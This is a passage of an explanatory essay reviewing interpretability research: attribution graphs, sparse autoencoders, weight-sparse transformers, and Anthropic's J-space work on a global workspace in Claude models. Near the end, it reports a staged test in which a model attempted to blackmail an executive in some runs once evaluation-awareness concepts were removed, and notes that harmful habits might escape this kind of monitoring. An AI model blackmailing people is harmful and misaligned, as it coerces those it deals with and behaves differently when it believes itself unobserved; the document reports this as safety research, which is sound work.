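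A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Anthropic released the software two months later, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reports that several groups have since rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the findings. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a small Google model activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", although it also has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The review adds that, in many cases, error nodes still prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

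### Is the network sparse, or only the graph?

The transcoder's training penalises active features, the graph leaves out inactive ones, and pruning deletes most of the arrows. These steps would produce a small graph for almost any network, so the graph's size alone is not evidence that the network is sparse. A small graph could be evidence of sparsity if it accurately predicts the network's behaviour, including when someone alters parts of the network.

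In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Error nodes make an attribution graph match the original output automatically, so its accuracy has to be tested on the intermediate steps.

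The results on that test are mixed. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. When they altered features in both the fitted model and the original, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. So the graphs seem fairly reliable for single steps but unreliable for long chains.

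A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the causal structure. In one case, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop visible in the longer one, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthen each other. If the original model has this loop too, the shorter graph represents the model less faithfully.

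Even a perfectly faithful graph would describe the model's computation on only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. The billiard table had the same difficulty, because few links were active at any moment but nearly all were active at some time.

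A transcoder does have weights between its features that stay the same for every prompt, but they are dense. Its millions of features share the same space, so they are all connected, and even features that are never active together can have strong weights between them. This is the interference that superposition predicts, as with rain and chess in the triangle. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter it out by counting connections more heavily when their features are often active together. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense, but the filter relied heavily on how often features were active together, and it misses any feature whose function is to keep another inactive. When they looked only at features involved in adding two-digit numbers, most of the connections were interpretable.

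Rewarding sparsity can also obscure a simple rule. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as the modular addition network does. Attribution graphs for the same task show something closer to a lookup table, with one feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, another for 7 and 8, and so on. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures because their training preserves information but not shape. The table is sparser because it needs only a few active entries for each pair of numbers, while a rotation involves several quantities at once. But the rotation is shorter to describe and probably easier to understand as a whole.

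The features that lead a model to output a particular word can also be split by context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features. A person who wants to know when the model outputs "during" has to combine several of these features.

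### Sparse features in random networks

If learning produces sparse, readable features, models that haven't been trained should mostly lack them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published weights, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers. As a control, they fed a finished model random noise in place of each word.

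They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each one from examples of text. To score the feature, the same model then used the explanation to try to tell which marked words really activated it. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations from trained and random networks about equally well in many settings.

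A random network has learned nothing, so the sparse, readable features an autoencoder finds in it can't come from a world model. They most likely come from the text. Particular words and topics are rare, so the input is already a mixture of rarely active features, and multiplying it by a random matrix gives another mixture of the same features. Heap's team also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were.

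In trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. In random networks, features in every layer mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average readability scores fail to show anything extra in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra there. Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks, in single-layer language models and in networks trained on chess. In Heap's own experiments, the gap was wider for the smallest models.

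The control is a strong objection to treating readable features as evidence of a sparse world model. It is a weaker objection to attribution graphs because it examined features, not the links between them. The digit experiment with 36 + 59 would be very unlikely to give the same result in a random network, which doesn't produce a correct answer for an intervention to change. So the best evidence that the graphs capture something the model learned comes from interventions on particular links, but these have mostly tested single steps in a few well-chosen examples.

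### Dense features and the unexplained remainder

Some features are active on a large share of tokens even though the autoencoder is trained to keep features sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, tested whether these dense features are a flaw in the autoencoder. The researchers removed the directions the features occupied from the model's activations and trained new autoencoders on what was left. The new autoencoders had far fewer dense features, which suggests that the density was in the language model. Some of the original dense features tracked information that matters at almost every token, such as the position in the text. Heap and colleagues make a related point about chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A method that looks for rare features may work worst on features that a model uses all the time.

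Dense features can be easy to understand. A person can easily grasp "how far into the sentence this word is", even though nearly everything the model does may depend on it. In a causal graph, such a feature would be a hub with many outgoing arrows, which is much less of a problem than a variable with many interacting causes.

What the features don't capture is more worrying, because nobody can say what it contains. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small research model with 10 million features, and about 22% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Adding features reduced the error, but with diminishing returns in how much of each graph they could explain. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024)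 showed that a linear function of a model's activations predicts about half of an autoencoder's error, so the error is not just noise. It could consist of millions of rare concepts that a bigger autoencoder would find, in which case the model's description would be long but still sparse, or it could be a dense computation that has no sparse description. Both would currently appear in the graph as error nodes.

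Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. The modular addition network fits the conjecture very well, and the successful quarter of attribution graphs fits it to some extent. The other three quarters don't refute it, since the tools are known to miss attention and to have too few features. But researchers chose the tasks in the successful cases partly because they expected to understand them, so these cases are weak evidence of how much of a large model is sparse. Training a network with most of its weights fixed at zero would avoid part of the difficulty, because researchers could read the links from the network itself instead of from a replacement model.

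## Training networks to be sparse, and what it costs

Ordinary training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. This is mainly because of the training method and the hardware, so the weights would be dense whether or not the world was sparse.

### Why ordinary training produces dense weights

Suppose we want to learn a sparse causal graph of 20 variables directly. Even if we already know the variables' causal order, there are 190 possible arrows. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2^190 possible graphs, or about 10^57. That is too many to try one by one, and we can't add a small fraction of an arrow to see whether the predictions improve slightly.

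Neural networks avoid this search by giving every possible link a weight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the prediction error. It then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. This works for billions of weights at once, but only because every link exists from the start and has an adjustable strength. Training makes many weights small, but it doesn't specifically push any of them to zero.

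Zeros also save little computing time. Networks run on graphics processors, which are fast because they multiply large, unbroken blocks of numbers. If the zeros are scattered, the chip either multiplies by them anyway or fetches the other weights one at a time, which is much slower. A developer who wants the best predictions for the money will therefore train a dense network.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

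In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with far fewer links. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix by magnitude and set the rest to zero, removing those links. The next step could still change any weight, so a removed link could return if it was useful enough. The models started dense, and the number of non-zero weights fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero at the end.

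The training text was Python code written by other language models. The team added one dense table of how likely each token is to follow any given token, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store this information. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it is easy to understand because every entry has the same kind of meaning.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons and the individual channels through which layers read and write, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges. A search procedure learned which nodes to keep, with a penalty for each node it kept. It froze every other node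 at its average activation, so those nodes carried no information about the prompt. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15).

### From an opening quote to a closing one

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. One of the sparse models predicts the matching closing quote with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, small enough to trace from input to output.

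In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quote and write to two channels. One channel is a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of quote. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

The next step happens in a later attention layer. Each head there compares a number at the current token, called the query, with a number at each earlier token, called the key. It then copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens that match best. Here the query is nearly constant, the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type, so at the end of the string the head skips the words in between and copies the type of the opening quote. The model closes with a double quote if the value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

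Each step relates only a few quantities, so a person can hold it in mind. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter for other text. When the team looked at the circuit's nodes across all the training text, only some kept exactly the same meaning.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If two of the first 20 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.1, but if the list goes on for 200 tokens, it drops to 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on very long nested lists, and on ordinary lists that follow a comment containing a stray opening bracket.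 It did both, and even the unpruned model failed on the long lists. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much better evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model than a tidy diagram is.

Even so, the simplified description of this circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. The team chose to study three circuits that looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work.

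### Circuit size, accuracy and scale

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing a circuit from the sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding weights while keeping the same number non-zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. There are then more possible positions for the non-zero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. The largest models had 1.9 billion weights, of which at most 14.8 million were non-zero. Gao and colleagues say that keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge.

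Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of similar capability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost". He explains that sparse training guarantees that the model has few links, with none of the interference weights that join unrelated features in a transcoder. The team considers it infeasible to build the most capable models this way, but hopes to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

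A less compute-intensive use of sparse models might be to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Training rewarded correct predictions even when the first few layers came from one model and the rest from the other. They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type, and used a bridge to transfer that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These results are preliminary and cover only two very simple behaviours.

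### Small circuits that mislead

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained similar models on simple English stories. He again found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two tasks, with a weaker and less consistent difference on a third. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which he made by changing a pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The training stories would not have taught the model this rule, so the pruning method must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

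Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

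Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this made the circuits smaller. He thinks using the averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these might have needed around 100 nodes even for a simple task such as matching a pronoun to a name. He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The 16-fold difference may partly reflect how easily the search finds shortcuts in each kind of model, which someone could check by repeating the comparison with a stricter test of faithfulness.

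In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this restored at least 75% of the weight's effect, switching the weight on everywhere else restored at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

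| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, with 70 million weights (dense) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture. It favours the sparse one by a factor of about six. But even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no known short rule. Some may have rules that the language model failed to find, and others may make sense only together with their neighbours.

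### Lost knowledge or inefficient methods

Sparse models need huge resources, but any knowledge in a dense model can technically be put in sparse form, because a network can do a dense calculation in small steps, as with the odd-number lamp. For example, a tree of 999 units that each add two numbers can replace a neuron that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, using 1,998 connections instead of 1,000. Most of the partial sums would mean nothing to a person, though, so the practical question is whether a network that people could read would have to make worse predictions.

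Much of the inefficiency of sparse training comes from current methods. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other circuits together perform about 60 trillion. Training also calculates an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that are then reset to zero, and it leaves many neurons that never activate. Gao and colleagues doubt that even purpose-built chips could make irregular sparsity as efficient as dense multiplication, because the wiring to deliver each weight separately takes up space. Such a hardware limit would not restrict what a sparse network can represent.

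If dense models had knowledge that sparse models lacked, they should predict some tokens well that sparse models predict poorly. Gao and colleagues compared losses token by token and found a correlation of 0.93 between a sparse and a dense model. The correlation between two dense models that differed only in their random starting point was 0.94. This suggests that sparse and dense models learn much the same things. The evidence is limited because small models of simple code may have little knowledge that is hard to represent sparsely.

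Another way to separate the cost of training from the limits of sparse form is to train a dense model first. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

A row of new units sits between A and B, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with 10 inputs and 10 outputs accounts for 100 links in W with only 20 numbers. The method reproduced the original model's predictions as well as a transcoder did, using less than 1% of the training data, and gave circuits with fewer units and edges. For the larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, the team replaced only one matrix. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they replaced all 48 matrices in the attention layers and MLPs, then retrained the non-zero numbers to stop small errors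 from accumulating. So at least some of the density in trained weights can be removed without compute-intensive sparse training. But the new units still read from the model's original neurons and channels, many of which have no clear meaning.

Making the activations sparse seems much cheaper than making the weights sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of each MLP and the number of its neurons that could be active at once. The loss roughly followed a formula, where M is the width and K is the number of active neurons:

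loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. The main model had 8,192 neurons in each MLP, with only 8 active at a time, while a dense model with the same loss needed only 1,024. But the sparse model's neurons were easier to describe. Given a description of one neuron, a language model could tell which passages activated it with 87% accuracy for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing. The neurons are not necessarily easier to connect into a causal graph, because the sparse models' weights are still dense.

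Some useful knowledge may also be hard to put in a readable form. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, although much wider models might make it unnecessary. They also admit that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If the world has a long tail of weak causes, a model with few links would also have to leave many of them out.

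Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by tracking how much extra compute sparse networks need as methods improve. If that fell from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10 while the circuits stayed small and faithful, the original gap was mostly inefficiency. If the circuits had to grow steadily denser to match each improvement in a dense model, that would suggest some of the dense model's knowledge has no readable form. It would also help to check whether the dense model's remaining advantage is spread over all tokens or concentrated on those that depend on many things at once. Matching the dense model's accuracy would not be enough to settle the question, because a sparse network can be unreadable too. The evidence so far fits inefficiency better, but nearly all of it comes from small models doing easy tasks.

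### A sparse graph without labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the central problem would remain even if researchers could turn any network into a sparse causal graph without any drawbacks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he considers a graph much like the garden example, with the season in place of the clouds. He points out that the graph looks easy to understand largely because of its labels, and that the mathematics would be the same if the variables had random strings for names.

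In the garden, for instance, we could rename the sprinkler Q2, the rain K9 and the wet grass Z4. Anyone can still work out that Z4 is on with probability 0.99 when Q2 and K9 are both on. But if the neighbours put up a tent, nobody can tell which arrow it removes. Wentworth thinks interpretability is this task of matching a model's internal variables to things in the world. A variable labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees, and the label may give us false confidence.

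A commenter on the essay accepts the main point but objects that size matters. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is understandable in practice. A general world model would probably be that large, even if it were a causal graph.

Other critics say that labels are informative when people build a model by hand. If someone chose a variable to stand for rain and connected it to a rain gauge, we know what it measures. Most causal graphs in use today are built this way. But nobody can write out by hand everything that a large network learns, so a causal graph with the same abilities would also have to be learned, and its variables would not come with names. Even in ordinary software, programmers often find that a variable's meaning no longer matches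 its name.

The most convincing reply is that researchers would learn a lot from a network's structure, before labelling a single node, if they discovered that it was performing a known kind of calculation on a large causal graph. They could trace any one prediction back through the graph, see which parts never affect one another, and recognise familiar calculations. Epidemic simulators and video game software are too large for any one person to know completely, but people can still understand them part by part. These programs have an advantage that a learned graph lacks, however, because the people who wrote them chose and named the parts.

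Sparse links also make the labels easier to find and check, a benefit missing from Wentworth's argument. We can often work out what a node stands for if it depends on three others that we already understand, but if it depends on 3,000, we mostly have to guess from examples. We can trust the name "quote detector" partly because anyone can look at the few weights that feed that node.

Labelling nodes is still slow. Gao's team spent about a day on a circuit of 12 nodes. At that pace, one researcher could label about 3,000 nodes a year and would need more than 300,000 years to label a graph with a billion nodes. Software can do much of the labelling, as in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, but there it found reliable rules for only a minority of weights. In a language model, the words at the input and output already have meanings, so people can work inwards from both ends. The hardest nodes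 to label are probably those many steps from both ends.

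## Whether language models keep a small set of reportable concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic labelled activity deep inside language models by the words it made the models more likely to output. They were looking for a bottleneck like the one in global workspace theory, which Bengio's design includes as the small conscious state c_t. Anthropic's models have no component designed for this, so any bottleneck in them must have developed during training.

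If language models keep a small set of reportable concepts, a person might be able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading a short list of words at each step. The team mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

### From an activation to a list of words

At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the final layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed output matrix, W_U, to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Earlier layers encode information differently, so applying W_U directly to their numbers often gives nonsense. The team's Jacobian lens estimates how to translate an earlier layer's numbers into the final layer's.

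A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t alters the final layer at that token and at all later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry is the change in one number in the final layer per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ. The team calculated this table for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to the model's training text, and took the average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages, all tokens t and all t′ ≥ t

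To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by the average table and treat the result as if it came from the final layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, as the model does before producing its own output, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the largest shares are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

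Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, which are 2 and 1 at some layer. On average, each unit of the first adds (1, 0) to the final layer, and each unit of the second adds (1, 3). The translation is then 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 3) = (3, 3). If the output matrix has the row (1, 1) for "spider" and (1, −1) for "ant", then "spider" scores 6 and "ant" scores 0, ignoring the rescaling. Multiplying each row by the table in advance gives each word a direction at the earlier layer, called its J-lens vector. For "spider" this is (1, 4), and its dot product with the activation is 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, the same score as before.

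The average matters because a single passage can mislead. In a question about a spider's legs, activity that represents "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8". It has no such effect in most other passages, so the average mainly reflects its tendency to make the model output the word "spider".

An older tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question whose hidden steps were "color", "Mars" and "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed all three words in order. The Jacobian lens is still an approximation, because a network's response to a change isn't exactly proportional to the change and varies from passage to passage.

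### How much the J-space holds

Each layer has more J-lens vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such combination, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

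A limit of 25 vectors guarantees a short list, just as training a sparse autoencoder guarantees few active features. So the team also measured how many vectors were worth including. They added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the network. Together, the middle-layer vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

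Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because related words appear together. After the model had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the lens's top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category rather than the individual items. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

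Six unrelated ideas is close to the three to five chunks people can hold in working memory, so the list at any moment is short enough to read. But most of the model's features are outside the J-space. The researchers compared a sparse autoencoder's features with the J-lens vectors, setting aside features that simply trigger the next token. At most about 15% of the features in any layer lined up with a few words. Features outside the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down. Both are easy to understand once found, so a feature can be comprehensible even if it is outside the J-space.

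### Reporting, holding and silent reasoning

The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the part of the activation along the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". This isn't very surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. Testing concepts that the model uses but doesn't output is more informative.

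For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, with substitutes chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8".

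The team also built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about that concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. The table shows the share of trials in which the substitute ranked among the top five possible outputs in the naming test, or the matching answer ranked first in the two-step test.

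| Part swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance of each representation in the naming test and 10–15% in the two-step test, yet it produced most of the effect. In the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-space values at their original levels so that later layers couldn't copy the change into the J-space. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the rest of the representation also worked mostly through the J-space. This is strong evidence that a small, nameable part of the activity carries the hidden step in short questions like these.

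The model can also hold a concept on request while doing something else. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", it had "orange" in its J-space midway through "crookedly". When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, it had "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When told to ignore a concept, it had that concept in its J-space less often than when told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

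These instructions barely affected the rest of the activity. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-space, but a separate measure of whether the code was Python, taken with the J-space component removed, hardly changed. So a word in the J-space doesn't always match how the rest of the network represents the input.

Global workspace theory also predicts that many processes can use the same piece of information. To test this, the team swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each time the model gave the answer for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers.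 Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them doesn't match the vectors for the number words. Either way, the results support flexible reuse well for countries but much less for the other categories.

### Fluent text without the J-space

The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers to find out what the rest of the network can do alone. They kept the vectors for words that the model was already likely to output next, so as to disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words. The model still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they removed vectors over the widest range of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse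 than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

The same information can be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another. The team gave the model eight passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the language's name in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space during that task too, so a word's presence there doesn't prove that the model is using it.

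In another test, the model had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are on each line. It did this well with no numbers in its J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered "46". Changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same change had no effect on where the model broke lines. A person who read only the J-space would miss the number of characters so far, a simple quantity that the model's predictions depend on.

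Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is necessary for tasks that use information flexibly, but not for well-practised processing. They admit that they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will involve, which limits how much people can learn about a model's behaviour from the J-space. In a staged scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Reading the J-space had therefore identified something that influenced the model's behaviour. But a harmful habit that training had reinforced enough might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

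### From a short list to a causal graph

Even a complete list of active concepts would leave out the causal links between them. Gurnee and colleagues note that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how the model relates them. Twenty-five concepts form 300 possible pairs, any of which could be linked. Bengio's prior requires both small factors and a small conscious state, and counting the active concepts tests only whether the state is small.

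The best evidence about the links comes from an attribution graph that the team built with J-lens vectors as its nodes. Given "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 answers 49. The graph has nodes for 21, 42 and 49, with another node, "doubled", feeding into 42. The researchers tested it with swaps:

| Swap | Answer that should follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
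| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the new sum | Almost no effect |

Replacing 21 or 42 with 63 gave different answers, so the model must have been doing further arithmetic on these values. This part of the calculation is sparse and easy to follow. But the graph doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17, because that happened outside the J-space. The team also selected and grouped the nodes by hand. Graphs of this kind are markedly less complete than the transcoder graphs described earlier, and most of the influence on the answer passes through unnamed remainder nodes.

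The network's weights connect J-space concepts unusually widely. The MLP blocks in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. If many components only read a concept, it is just a hub that affects many others. But because many components also write to these patterns, a concept such as "fake" might depend directly on a very large number of features that have no word. A small set of reportable concepts could therefore depend on a dense causal model.

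### Comparison with the human workspace

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, responded to the research in a commentary. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, call the finding a landmark. They see clear parallels with the brain in the J-space's limited capacity, its wide connections and its role in deliberate reasoning. (Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a language model has subjective experiences.)

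In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the Anthropic team hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. The team then added an experiment that replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input patterns. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as they adjusted the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

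Dehaene and Naccache consider 25 concepts high compared with most estimates of human working memory. They suspect the lens inflates the number by counting several words for one idea, and that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind". The model also lacks the brain's feedback loops. For each token, information passes through the layers only once, although the model can extend its reasoning by writing text and reading it back.

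They also raise a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a model from what it can report. People often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and earlier research at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it added two numbers differed greatly from the method it used. The J-space can contain the right intermediate results, such as 21 and 42, without the method that produced them.

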